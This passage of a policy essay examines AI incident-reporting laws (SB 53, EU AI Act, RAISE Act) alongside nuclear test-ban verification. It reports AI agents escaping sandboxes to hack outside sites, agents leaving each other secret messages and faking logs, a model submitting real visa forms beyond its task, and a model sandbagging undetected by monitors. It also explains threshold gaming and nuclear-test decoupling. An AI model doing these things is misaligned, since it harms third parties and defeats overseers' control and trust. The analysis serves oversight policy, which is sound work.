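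Outsiders uncovered other incidents. Independent security researchers revealed in September that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages, in May. Reuters linked the company to agents that had taken over a German website the same month. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes how Google's Gemini hacked three companies during tests by an outside laboratory. Google told the public nearly two months later, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

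These are only the incidents that someone noticed and made public. When KQED reported on the attack in July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers that had disclosed a model escaping containment. Meta disclosed an incident within weeks, and Google's became public later. The earlier lack of disclosures from Meta and Google was therefore poor evidence that their models had not been involved in incidents.

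### Whether the attack counted as an incident

California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. Most kinds of incident count only if they involve a death, an injury or catastrophic harm. Catastrophic harm means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold". The office later told Mission Local that the law was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. The attack had killed no one, and nobody suggested that it caused close to $1 billion in damage.

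One clause of SB 53 can apply even when no harm has occurred. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The clause exempts evaluations designed to bring out such behaviour, and KQED cites the exclusion of safety evaluations as one reason OpenAI had nothing to report. But OpenAI had designed its evaluation to measure hacking. According to the outside investigation that Mission Local describes, the agents also left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which looks a lot like deceiving the developer. A stricter official could have argued that the clause applied, but the state took the narrower view. Since the company first decides whether to file, a clause whose scope is unclear is unlikely to produce many reports.

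State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

The European Union's AI Act uses a different definition. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report "serious incidents" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four results:

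- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Lawyers disagree about whether the attack on Hugging Face qualified. Fischer and Presta write that it arguably produced none of these results. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that OpenAI had to report it but that the law may not cover future incidents. The Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but they are not binding. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also raises doubt about whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing. At least one of the models that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased.

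OpenAI reported the attack to the AI Office anyway. According to Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, it did not formally report the RubyGems incident or the one involving the German website, which suggests that the company may be reading the duty narrowly. OpenAI said its agents had used RubyGems for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had looked for security flaws to exploit. If OpenAI's account was right, it may have had nothing to report. But OpenAI held the logs, so the AI Office would have had to ask it for the evidence needed to check that account.

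### Definitions and deadlines

New York's RAISE Act takes effect at the beginning of 2027. A federal reporting process has also existed since October 2026, but it has no statutory basis.

| | What developers must report | Deadline | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Serious incidents, which under the code include serious cybersecurity breaches | "Without undue delay", or 2 to 15 days under the code | In force, with enforcement powers since August |
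| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January |
| New York, RAISE Act | Essentially the same incidents as in California | 72 hours | Takes effect in 2027 |
| Federal process | Any incident involving a company's models | "Immediately" | In use, with no stated penalty |

The European code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, makes the Act's vague deadline more precise. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Each period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved. Developers must then send updates until they have resolved the incident. The code's category for cybersecurity breaches fits the Hugging Face attack much better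 than anything in the Californian definition.

Fischer and Presta note that Illinois has passed a law with the same 72-hour deadline as New York's and essentially the same definition. They found no breakout so far that clearly met that definition. If the New York law had been in effect during the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI probably would not have had to report the attack, so the deadline would not have applied.

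Shorter deadlines also help little if they start only when the company discovers the incident. In July a model that Anthropic was testing sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, reports that Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. The police complained of a delay of about two months. Most of that time passed before Anthropic knew about the tip, so better monitoring could have shortened the delay by weeks, while cutting the deadline from fifteen days to three would have shortened it by several days at most.

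OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and waited a month before reporting it by email to a general public inbox. It later apologised for holding back its preliminary findings until it had finished its internal investigation. A 72-hour reporting deadline would have made a real difference if the law had covered the incident.

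### What an authority must do with a report

None of these rules requires a developer to stop using a model when someone files a report. An AI incident report leads to action only if an official decides to act, whereas an inspection requested under the Chemical Weapons Convention goes ahead unless the council votes to stop it.

California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) must review the reports that developers submit. Members of the public can also report incidents confidentially through the same portal, described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, but the office may choose whether to review those reports. Hugging Face could therefore have reported the attack as a member of the public, but the office could have chosen not to review its report.

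A developer's report can be short. It must give the date and nature of the incident and say whether the incident was associated with the use of a frontier model, according to the law firm DWT (2025). The state may pass the report to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other agencies. The report is exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders cannot check what a company told the state. From 2027 the office must publish an anonymised summary each year. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

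The AI Office has more power, since it can demand documents, test a model itself and eventually have it restricted or withdrawn from the European market. In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, announced that the office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about the Hugging Face attack and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays the Euronews report, adds that the office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient.

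This is a modest result, and several news outlets called it an investigation, which Virkkunen did not. Still, unlike the Californian law, OpenAI's report put the incident before an authority that could ask for more.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation even though nobody had filed a report under SB 53. OpenAI also let the research groups METR and Redwood Research investigate. They could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May, and they agreed not to assess the company's safeguards or its response. They still learned a great deal about the agents, including that about 1,200 had found a hidden message board and about 700 had joined the attack. But a company that chooses its investigators' questions can keep its own conduct out of the findings, and no law in California or the EU required an independent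 investigation.

### The visa applications and the federal process

Anthropic's best-known disclosure of the autumn concerned an incident that did almost no damage. The company had told a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it. It filed one incomplete visa application in May and 19 in August. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) report in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that the State Department processed none of them and that nobody had hacked its systems.

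Anthropic discovered this and other incidents in late September and told the State Department on 8 October. Nothing in the accounts suggests that the department had noticed the applications itself, and no American law clearly required the disclosure. Anthropic gave the government information it might otherwise never have had, whereas Hugging Face had already announced the attack by the time OpenAI came forward.

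The White House responded the next day through the Super Intelligence Force, a task force of senior officials it had recently set up ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). The force said that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm, and that this was "not optional". Curi and colleagues note that the statement left enforcement and penalties unclear. At its first formal meeting a few days later, the force assigned Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to design a process for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents.

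The White House statement was an incomplete if-then commitment. It set an urgent deadline but did not define an incident, set a penalty or explain what the government would do with a report. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a separate and explicitly voluntary document from NIST, NSA and CISA, supplied the definitions. A "control incident" occurs when agents take significant actions that nobody instructed them to take and that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. An agent that follows an attacker's hidden instructions doesn't count, because someone did instruct it. A "near-miss" is an event that creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one.

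Under this definition, an incident counts even if it causes no harm and affects nobody outside the company. It would cover the visa applications, since the operator had confined the task to a practice form. It would also cover the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI had told its agents to hack but not to leave the sandbox. State officials read California's definition as covering neither.

California's SB 53 allows the Office of Emergency Services to accept a federal reporting standard in place of its own if the federal one is at least as strict. The statutory text published by Counsel Stack lists guidance documents alongside laws and regulations, so a future federal standard could qualify without an act of Congress.

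### Whistleblowers

All these duties fall on the company. An employee who reports an incident that the company missed or decided not to report can set off a trigger the company doesn't control.

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or that it has broken the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and update the employee on their response to the report. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments to the bill that reduced the number of people who qualify and weakened the safeguards.

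SB 53's narrow definition of an incident limits whistleblowing as well as the company's own duty to report. Suppose an OpenAI engineer had seen the irregular activity in May and wanted to tell the state. If she worked on computing infrastructure and had no responsibility for safety risks, SB 53 would not have protected her. Even in a safety role, she could not easily have argued that the company was breaking SB 53 by keeping quiet, since officials later said that the July attack itself was not reportable. She would have needed reason to fear a catastrophe, or she would have had to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who reasonably believe that their employer has broken some other law.

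European protection is broader. Since August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act, and it protects contractors, former employees and job applicants as well as current staff. National authorities must normally acknowledge a report within seven days, follow it up and give feedback within three months. These requirements are the closest any of these systems comes to an automatic response. The AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models, is an EU body rather than a national authority, but it has run its own anonymous reporting channel since November 2025. Companies that build products on someone else's model can also complain to it. In New York, general labour law protects employees who report illegal or dangerous conduct.

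Reports are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how often employees use these channels. The most prominent warnings from employees in 2026 were public. More than 1,000 people at leading AI companies signed a letter calling for a slowdown, according to Mission Local. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher resigned in September with a warning that AI could "kill all humans". Such warnings don't oblige any authority to respond, but they added to the public alarm that led Newsom to order new safety proposals that month. No one has yet shown that the official channels have had a comparable effect. Still, a general warning is much less useful to an investigator than a dated report of a particular event. Fear of retaliation may partly explain the shortage of specific reports.

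### Three ways that reporting rules miss incidents

In April 2026, three months before the attack on Hugging Face, Gomez and colleagues examined the European and Californian laws alongside an escalation procedure they had designed. In a summary in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado identify three design patterns that could leave incidents undetected or misclassified.

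If a duty to report depends on the eventual harm, a developer may be unable to tell whether the duty applies. It may know that someone has stolen its model's weights, or that a model has helped a user with a weapon, but be unable to see what happens next. Anyone who could observe the harm may know nothing about the cause. The paper recommends reporting before harm occurs if there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single organisation can see the whole chain of events. International health rules already take this approach by requiring countries to notify the World Health Organization of even a single case of smallpox.

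Judging each incident separately can understate the severity of the whole. At the peak of an episode that the paper examines, users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, generated about 6,700 sexualised images an hour of people who had not consented. Any one image might rate 2 or 3 on a five-point severity scale, while all of them together would rate 4 or 5. SB 53 refers to "a single incident" and has no rule for combining incidents. European financial regulation requires banks to combine computer failures that share a root cause. A similar rule might have linked OpenAI's incidents at RubyGems, the German website and Hugging Face, which all involved agents acting outside the limits of their tasks.

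Some triggers rely on legal tests that are hard to apply. To decide whether an incident breached "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights", a developer would have to list those obligations, determine what breaks each one and find signs of a breach in its own data before the deadline. California's thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion are far easier to apply, but they exclude a breach that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm without reaching either figure. Financial regulation falls in between, with thresholds that include effects on more than 10 percent of users or 100,000 clients, disruption lasting over 24 hours, and losses above €100,000.

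The full paper adds a fourth pattern. Some harms have no beginning or end, such as the psychological effects of chatbots on vulnerable users, so no single event sets off a report. The paper recommends monitoring the normal rate of these harms and reporting unusual increases.

The evidence behind these findings is limited. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might have judged some of their ten test incidents differently. Their procedure also excluded a case in which OpenAI allegedly failed to alert the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting. The case was excluded because AI had not caused the shooting, although many people would want such a failure reported. But the Hugging Face attack soon provided a test the researchers had not chosen, and California's law did not cover it, largely because nobody had died or been injured.

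### Proposals for wider reporting

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (September 2026) makes seven recommendations, most of which address failures in the Hugging Face case.

| Recommendation | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near-misses | Laws wait for harm |
| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | The attack began in an internal test |
| Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases | OpenAI set the limits of the outside investigation |
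| Make it easier to tell whose agent did something | Hugging Face was attacked days before OpenAI identified its agents |
| Specify which data developers must keep | Agents had faked some of their logs |
| Try out legal protection for early, candid reports | Companies fear that their reports will be used against them |
| Require plans to fix failures, check them and share the lessons | Other developers may not learn what investigators found |

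In a September order, Governor Newsom asked California agencies how to make "a range of loss-of-control incidents" reportable. The resulting proposals, set out in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), would expand incident reporting and let the state order a model shut down immediately in an emergency. A report could then lead to more than a review, though officials would still have to decide whether to use that power. The legislature has not yet adopted these recommendations.

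OpenAI has asked California to toughen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Wheatley (2026) reports in *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* that in September the company also introduced its own framework for reporting misaligned behaviour and disclosed six more incidents. The framework may speed up disclosure, but OpenAI can change it at any time.

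The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) takes a more gradual approach. It defends the basic design of SB 53, under which companies choose their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies check what they say. It recommends that California ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents and work out how officials should sort through it. The paper warns that writing rules too early may lock in policies that don't work, but that waiting too long may leave the public exposed. Incident reports help because they give the government evidence without requiring it to decide in advance how to respond.

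*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that New York's RAISE Act leaves out too many developers and users. The Act's compute threshold does not account for an agent's tools, its autonomy or where it is deployed. Developers that release a model's weights may never see what other people's copies do. The paper proposes extending reporting to companies that deploy models, standardizing what reports contain and making them less burdensome to file.

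### The case against wider duties

A candid incident report can be used as evidence against the company that files it. It may record what failed, when engineers found out and which safeguards were missing, and Hoefer points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor would want those facts. If every near-miss creates legal risk, companies have a reason to investigate less thoroughly or write down less of what they find. GovAI proposes trialling safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and honestly. The Super Intelligence Force has urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. But if the protection covered the underlying negligence as well as the contents of the report, a company could escape the consequences of a careless test by reporting it promptly.

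Others doubt that reporting addresses the main problem. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, attributes the testing failures to faulty environments that cybersecurity standards several years old could have prevented. On this view, regulators would achieve more by making companies build secure sandboxes than by collecting incident reports. The two approaches are compatible, and without reports a regulator would have trouble finding out which companies had ignored the standards. Thallam also thinks that Congress could plausibly set up a reporting system.

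Wider reporting duties would also produce many more reports, including trivial ones, and an office that must review them all could overlook the few important ones. Attackers could exploit reports of unrepaired security flaws, which is one reason to keep those reports confidential, but confidentiality makes it harder for the public to see whether anyone acts on them.

These objections apply more strongly to a duty to report every anomaly than to a duty to report an agent's unauthorised entry into somebody else's computers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all had such incidents, and the organisation that owns the computers needs to know about an entry even if no one was hurt.

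## How each kind of trigger can be manipulated

A company can avoid officially reporting an AI incident by deciding that the incident doesn't meet the definition of a reportable one. Hiding an underground nuclear test is harder, because seismographs in other countries will record the seismic waves whatever the government decides. The government has to weaken the waves or disguise their cause.

### Muffling a nuclear explosion

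The main method is decoupling, which means setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity. In an ordinary underground test, the bomb is packed tightly against the rock, so much of its energy melts and deforms the rock and produces strong seismic waves. In a large enough cavity, the pressure spreads over so much wall that the rock springs back without permanent damage, and most of the energy raises the gas pressure in the cavity. Seismologists express the result as a decoupling factor, the bomb's real yield divided by the yield estimated from its seismic waves.

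Most of the evidence that a cavity can muffle a nuclear test comes from two explosions, according to the US National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012). In 1966 the United States set off Sterling, a nuclear explosion equivalent to 380 tons of TNT, in a salt cavity in Mississippi left by an earlier nuclear explosion. The seismic waves matched those of an ordinary explosion of about 5.4 tons, so the cavity had reduced the explosion's apparent size by a factor of about 70, known as the decoupling factor. In 1976 the Soviet Union exploded 8 to 10 kilotons at Azgir, in Kazakhstan, in a cavity about 74 metres across. The bomb was too large for the cavity to muffle fully, so the factor was only 12 to 15, and stations as far away as Canada recorded the test.

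According to the National Research Council, nobody could fully decouple a 70-kiloton test, and the test-ban treaty's network would confidently detect a 1-kiloton signal. The Council therefore calls it "doubly false" to argue, as some people have from the Sterling result, that a 70-kiloton test could pass for a 1-kiloton one.

Making the cavity is the hard part. To fully decouple a 1-kiloton explosion in salt, a government would need a spherical cavity about 50 metres across, or some 65,000 cubic metres, roughly a kilometre down. The volume needed grows in proportion to the yield. The cheapest method is to dissolve the salt, which takes around 460,000 cubic metres of fresh water, about seven times the cavity's volume. The government would have to find the water, dispose of the brine and hide the pumps and tanks from satellites. It would then have to replace the brine in the cavity with air,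 which could make the cavity collapse.

Hard rock is more common than salt, but it is more expensive to dig out, and its cracks could let radioactive gas escape. Chemical explosions in hard rock have shown decoupling factors of about 20 to 40. No one has tried a decoupled nuclear test in hard rock, so a government planning one could not be sure how well it would work.

Decoupling also weakens high-frequency waves less than low-frequency ones. For a fully decoupled 10-kiloton explosion, the calculated reduction falls from a factor of about 70 at low frequencies to about 15 at 10 cycles a second. High-frequency waves fade with distance, so a dense network of stations within about 1,600 kilometres removes part of the advantage of decoupling.

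### Hiding behind an earthquake or a mine

A government could instead fire its bomb during or soon after an earthquake, hoping the larger signal would hide the smaller one. The US Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, considered this in the *Executive Summary* of its 1988 study of seismic verification. Waiting for an earthquake right beside the test site would be impractical, so an evader would have to use a large one farther away. But a small explosion produces waves of higher frequency than a large earthquake, and a filter can separate them. A station in Norway had recorded a Soviet test of about half a kiloton roughly a minute after the waves from a large earthquake arrived. Filtering the recording made the test obvious, though it had been invisible before. The office concluded that earthquakes could not credibly hide explosions above 5 to 10 kilotons.

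In 2012 the National Research Council went further and concluded that earthquake signals could not effectively mask explosions. Carmichael (2025), in *Signals of Explosions in Earthquakes*, describes a test of that conclusion at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. His team scaled down real recordings of explosions in Nevada to imitate smaller ones and inserted them into recordings of earthquakes. The Seismological Society of America's *Could Seismic Signals from Earthquakes Mask the Signals of an Underground Explosion?* (2025) reports that a sensitive detector found a 1.7-ton explosion 97 percent of the time under ordinary conditions, but only 37 percent when the explosion's waves overlapped with those of an earthquake. The earthquake had to occur within 100 seconds of the explosion and about 250 kilometres away.

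This contradicts the 2012 conclusion for very small signals. A decoupled explosion of 34 to 68 tons in hard rock would look about as small as a 1.7-ton explosion if the decoupling factor was 20 to 40. The evader would need to keep a bomb ready until a suitable earthquake struck, then fire it within seconds. It would also have to contain the radioactive gas, which other instruments monitor for, so an earthquake alone is unlikely to hide a test completely.

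Mining offers more convenient cover for a nuclear test, since a large industrial country sets off big chemical explosions every day. But miners usually fire their charges in rapid sequence to break up more rock with less shaking, while a nuclear explosion releases all its energy at once and produces a different signal. The National Research Council judged it impractical to hide nuclear explosions above 10 to 50 tons this way.

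### Working up to a limit

A treaty that allows tests below some seismic magnitude can tempt governments to find out exactly where the limit is. According to the Pentagon paper that Keeny attached to his 1960 memorandum, such a treaty would only require a government to keep seismic readings below the limit, without setting a maximum yield.

Kistiakowsky's group pointed out that a government could work up through smaller explosions to at least half the permitted yield, or 9 to 10 kilotons at the proposed threshold of magnitude 4.75. This is caution rather than manipulation, because the explosion is below the limit.

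A country could manipulate a seismic reading by choosing a test site where a larger bomb gives the same reading. Depending on the surrounding rock, the reading could vary by a factor of two or more in equivalent yield. In 1979 the Soviet Union set off an explosion of about 0.3 kilotons in a Ukrainian coal mine, and the yield estimated from the seismic waves was only about a third of that, probably because the rock was soft.

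A government could not exploit random measurement error in the same way. The Office of Technology Assessment explained that a cheating government cannot predict whether the error will make a particular test look larger or smaller. Each additional test above the limit makes it more likely that at least one will look like a clear violation.

### How practical evasion is

The usual measure of a monitoring network is the smallest explosion it would detect 90 percent of the time. An evader cares about the largest explosion it would miss 90 percent of the time. In the parts of Asia, Europe and North Africa where seismic waves travel well, the National Research Council put these figures at 90 tons and 35 tons for a bomb in close contact with hard rock. Decoupling by a factor of 20 to 40 would raise the second figure to between 0.7 and 1.4 kilotons.

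The council judged evasion credible only below a few kilotons worldwide, and below a few hundred tons at most in well-monitored places. It considered Russia and China the most capable of evasion because of their experience with testing. Countries with less experience would find it harder to hide a test and to predict how well they had hidden it.

A government is more likely to be caught if it conducts several secret nuclear tests. If it has a 90 percent chance of hiding each test, and the risks are independent, its chance of hiding all of them is 81 percent for two tests, 73 percent for three and about 35 percent for ten. The nuclear powers have usually needed several tests to gain confidence in a new weapon. But one secret test might be worth the risk to a country that wanted to confirm its first design or check a repair to an old one.

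Some supporters of a nuclear test ban accused its opponents of exaggerating the difficulty of monitoring. Van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, argue that American officials who wanted to continue testing misrepresented the uncertainties in seismic monitoring and then called them a fatal flaw. Their main example is a 1974 treaty that limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations because some Soviet tests appeared to exceed the limit.

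Part of the problem was that hot rock beneath Nevada absorbs seismic energy, so a formula based on Nevada tests overestimates the size of explosions elsewhere. When American scientists applied it to their own 80-kiloton test in Alaska in 1965, it gave 300 kilotons. After the correction, a few Soviet tests still appeared to exceed the 150-kiloton limit, but no more than random error would produce. The Office of Technology Assessment found that about as many American tests appeared to exceed the limit when seismologists applied the same methods to them.

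The treaty would have reduced the uncertainty by requiring both sides to exchange data about their test sites once they ratified it. By not seeking ratification, the United States delayed the exchange until 1988 and helped preserve the uncertainty that its own officials were citing.

Van der Vink worked for a consortium of seismologists and Paine for an environmental group that had set up monitoring stations in the Soviet Union, so neither was a neutral observer. The Office of Technology Assessment reached similar conclusions about Soviet yields, but van der Vink had directed its study, so it is not independent support. Van der Vink and Paine's argument about yields does not show that anyone exaggerated decoupling, although the council's rebuttal of the 70-kiloton claim suggests that some people did. The dispute continued after the council's report. In *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*,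 a discussion at the conservative Heritage Foundation, Robinson, Foster and Scheber (2012) maintained that defence experts still disagreed about the technical issues.

### Manipulating AI thresholds

A developer that wants to stay below a capability threshold can test its model badly. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 5 percent of attempts. It will probably fail if the developer gives it one attempt, but it has a 92 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 50. Both tests would accurately record what happened, and the developer could defend the shorter one as a way to save money. Giving the model weak tools or stopping work on its prompts early would have a similar effect.

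The choice of tests matters as much as the effort put into them. A developer usually knows from earlier work what its model is good at, so it can rely on tests the model is likely to fail. Outsiders who see only the final scores cannot tell whether the developer chose the tests for that reason.

A model that suspects it is being tested could also distort the result without its developer's help. OpenAI reported in 2026 that GPT-6 Astra, when told to perform badly, could do so without the company's monitors noticing.

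With a compute threshold, the result is less open to judgment, but developers have more discretion over what to count. Three training runs of 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations each fall below the European threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>, but together they exceed it. A developer might describe them as separate projects even if each one builds on the last. Rules that count all the training behind a model, as California's rule does for later fine-tuning, prevent much of this. But someone still has to recognise that the runs belong together, which is harder if they took place in different data centres, companies or countries.

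A developer could get around a rule that relied on metering domestic data centres by moving its training run abroad. This would work less well against a rule that applied to every model on sale in a country, wherever it was trained.

More efficient training resembles decoupling because it produces the same capability with a smaller signal, in this case less compute. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as in an illustration in Anthropic's policy, a fixed compute threshold will be too high by a factor of 70 in just under four years. The salt-dome cavity used in the Sterling nuclear test reduced the seismic signal by the same factor. Developers have good commercial reasons to make training cheaper, so this usually isn't manipulation.

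A company can also rewrite the threshold. The Pentagon's 1960 proposal would have required every country in the treaty to agree to any change in the magnitude limit, whereas a company can usually change a voluntary framework by itself. It may have honest reasons, such as learning that the old wording was unworkable, and Anthropic explained its reasons publicly. A change is more suspicious if the company doesn't announce it, or makes it after seeing a test result that would have crossed the old threshold.

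### Preventing reports

Report-driven triggers depend on people, who can be bribed or frightened into silence. An employer might offer departing staff money not to talk, or threaten to end the career of anyone who does. Threats can be much cheaper than bribes, because the employer pays nothing if the employee believes the threat and keeps quiet. A successful threat also leaves little evidence, because it results in neither a complaint nor retaliation.

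A company that has to file the report can read the definition of an incident narrowly, as California officials did after the attack on Hugging Face. If the reporting deadline starts only when the company discovers an incident, it can also delay the deadline by looking less hard for incidents.

Governments have read definitions narrowly too. During a pause in nuclear testing from 1958 to 1961, the United States carried out 46 experiments, each designed to release no more nuclear energy than about a pound of explosive. President Eisenhower ruled that these were not nuclear weapon tests. Viktor Mikhailov, a former Russian minister of atomic energy, classified explosions below one ton as "laboratory experiments" and left them out of the official list of Soviet tests. The National Research Council considers such small explosions essentially impossible to detect from a distance, so other countries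 could not use seismographs to dispute either government's account.

### Why an authority must sometimes act without a complaint

Laws against retaliation help informants only if the employer cannot punish them in ways that are hard to prove. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) models what an authority can do when such punishment is possible. The model has four steps and three players: the authority, a manager who may break the rules, and an informant who sees what the manager does.

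1. The authority commits itself to two investigation rates, one for cases with a complaint and one for cases without.
2. The manager decides whether to break the rules. He also threatens to punish the informant if an investigation takes place.
3. The informant decides whether to complain.
4. The authority investigates at the announced rates. The manager sees whether there is an investigation, but not whether there was a complaint, and carries out his threat if there is one.

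Investigating every complaint and nothing else, which would be the best policy if informants always told the truth, would let the manager silence the informant. Any investigation would prove that she had complained, so the manager could threaten her with severe punishment. She would then stay silent, and the manager would never have to carry out the threat.

If the authority sometimes investigates without a complaint, the manager can no longer be sure that she caused an investigation. Suppose he thinks there is an even chance that she will complain, and the authority investigates 20 percent of cases with a complaint and 10 percent without. If an investigation happens, the chance that she complained is only two in three. More importantly, his threat becomes more burdensome to him, because to keep it credible he must punish her after every investigation, even when she didn't complain.

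Chassang and Padró i Miquel use a numerical example to compare particular policies. The manager gains 5 from breaking the rules and loses 10 if he is guilty and investigated. The informant gains 4 from an investigation of a guilty manager if she complained and 1 if she did not. He loses 20 if he punishes her enough that she loses 1, since retaliation takes effort and may get him into more trouble.

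If the authority investigates 0 percent of the time without a complaint and 100 percent of the time with one, the potential complainant gains 4 by complaining and nothing by staying silent, so any threatened punishment above 4 keeps her quiet. The rule-breaker never has to carry out the threat because no one investigates. He keeps his gain of 5, and the authority hears no complaints.

If the chance of an investigation is 10 percent when she stays silent and 20 percent when she complains, he would need to threaten a punishment above 7 to silence her. At exactly 7, her expected loss is 0.6 either way, because complaining gives her a 20 percent chance of losing 3 (a gain of 4 minus a punishment of 7) and silence gives her a 10 percent chance of losing 6. Even if she stayed silent, he would have a 10 percent chance of losing 10 from an investigation and another 140 from carrying out the punishment,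 for an expected loss of 15. If he lets her complain, he has a 20 percent chance of losing 10, for an expected loss of only 2. So he makes no threat, and she tells the truth.

He still breaks the rules because an expected cost of 2 is less than the gain of 5. The authority can fix this by raising both rates while keeping the second twice the first.

| Investigation rate without a complaint | Rate with a complaint | Manager's cost of silencing her | His cost if she complains | Result |
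|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0 | 10 | He breaks the rules and she stays silent |
| 10% | 20% | 15 | 2 | He breaks the rules and she complains |
| 25% | 50% | 37.5 | 5 | He gains nothing by breaking the rules |

The authority could prevent wrongdoing with fewer unprompted investigations than in the last row. With these numbers, the least burdensome policy that does so is to investigate half of all complaints and slightly more than 5 percent of other cases. The payoffs are invented, and different ones would change these rates, but the authority would still need some unprompted investigations.

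There are no complaints in the first and last rows of the table, in the first because the manager has silenced the informant and in the last because he has done nothing wrong. A regulator that hears no complaints from an AI company therefore cannot conclude that the company is behaving well. It learns more by changing its policy and watching how the number of complaints changes. If it moved from the policy in the second row to the one in the third and complaints stopped, that would reflect better behaviour, provided that informants did not make false complaints.

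The model assumes that the authority can commit to investigating people whom nobody has accused. A regulator with few staff may abandon such investigations when it is busy, and managers would notice. Chassang and Padró i Miquel suggest instead randomly changing some of the informants' answers before they reach the authority. The authority could then act on the answers it received without knowing which complaints were real.

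Unprompted investigations can also backfire if they harm innocent people. A manager who expects trouble whether or not he obeys the rules has less reason to obey them. The cover that protects an honest informant also protects one who wants to hurt an innocent manager.

### Accusations made for advantage

A company might accuse a rival in order to delay its next model, damage its reputation or learn something from the investigation. It would know enough about the technology to make a plausible accusation, and a confidential reporting channel would hide its identity from the rival. A penalty for abusive complaints discourages this only if the authority can tell an abusive complaint from a mistaken one, and a severe penalty would also deter honest informants.

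Governments can make accusations for similar reasons. On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary for arms control, accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and using decoupling to hide it. Four months earlier President Trump had said that the United States would start testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* reports that DiNanno mentioned the president's announcement immediately before discussing the Chinese tests. The accusation therefore supported a policy the United States had already announced, which is a reason to examine it carefully but does not show that it was false.

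Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, later said the event had a magnitude of about 2.75. The CTBTO (2026), which runs the monitoring network, confirmed that it had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart. It can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes or more, and these events were far below that level, so it could not determine their cause from the data alone.

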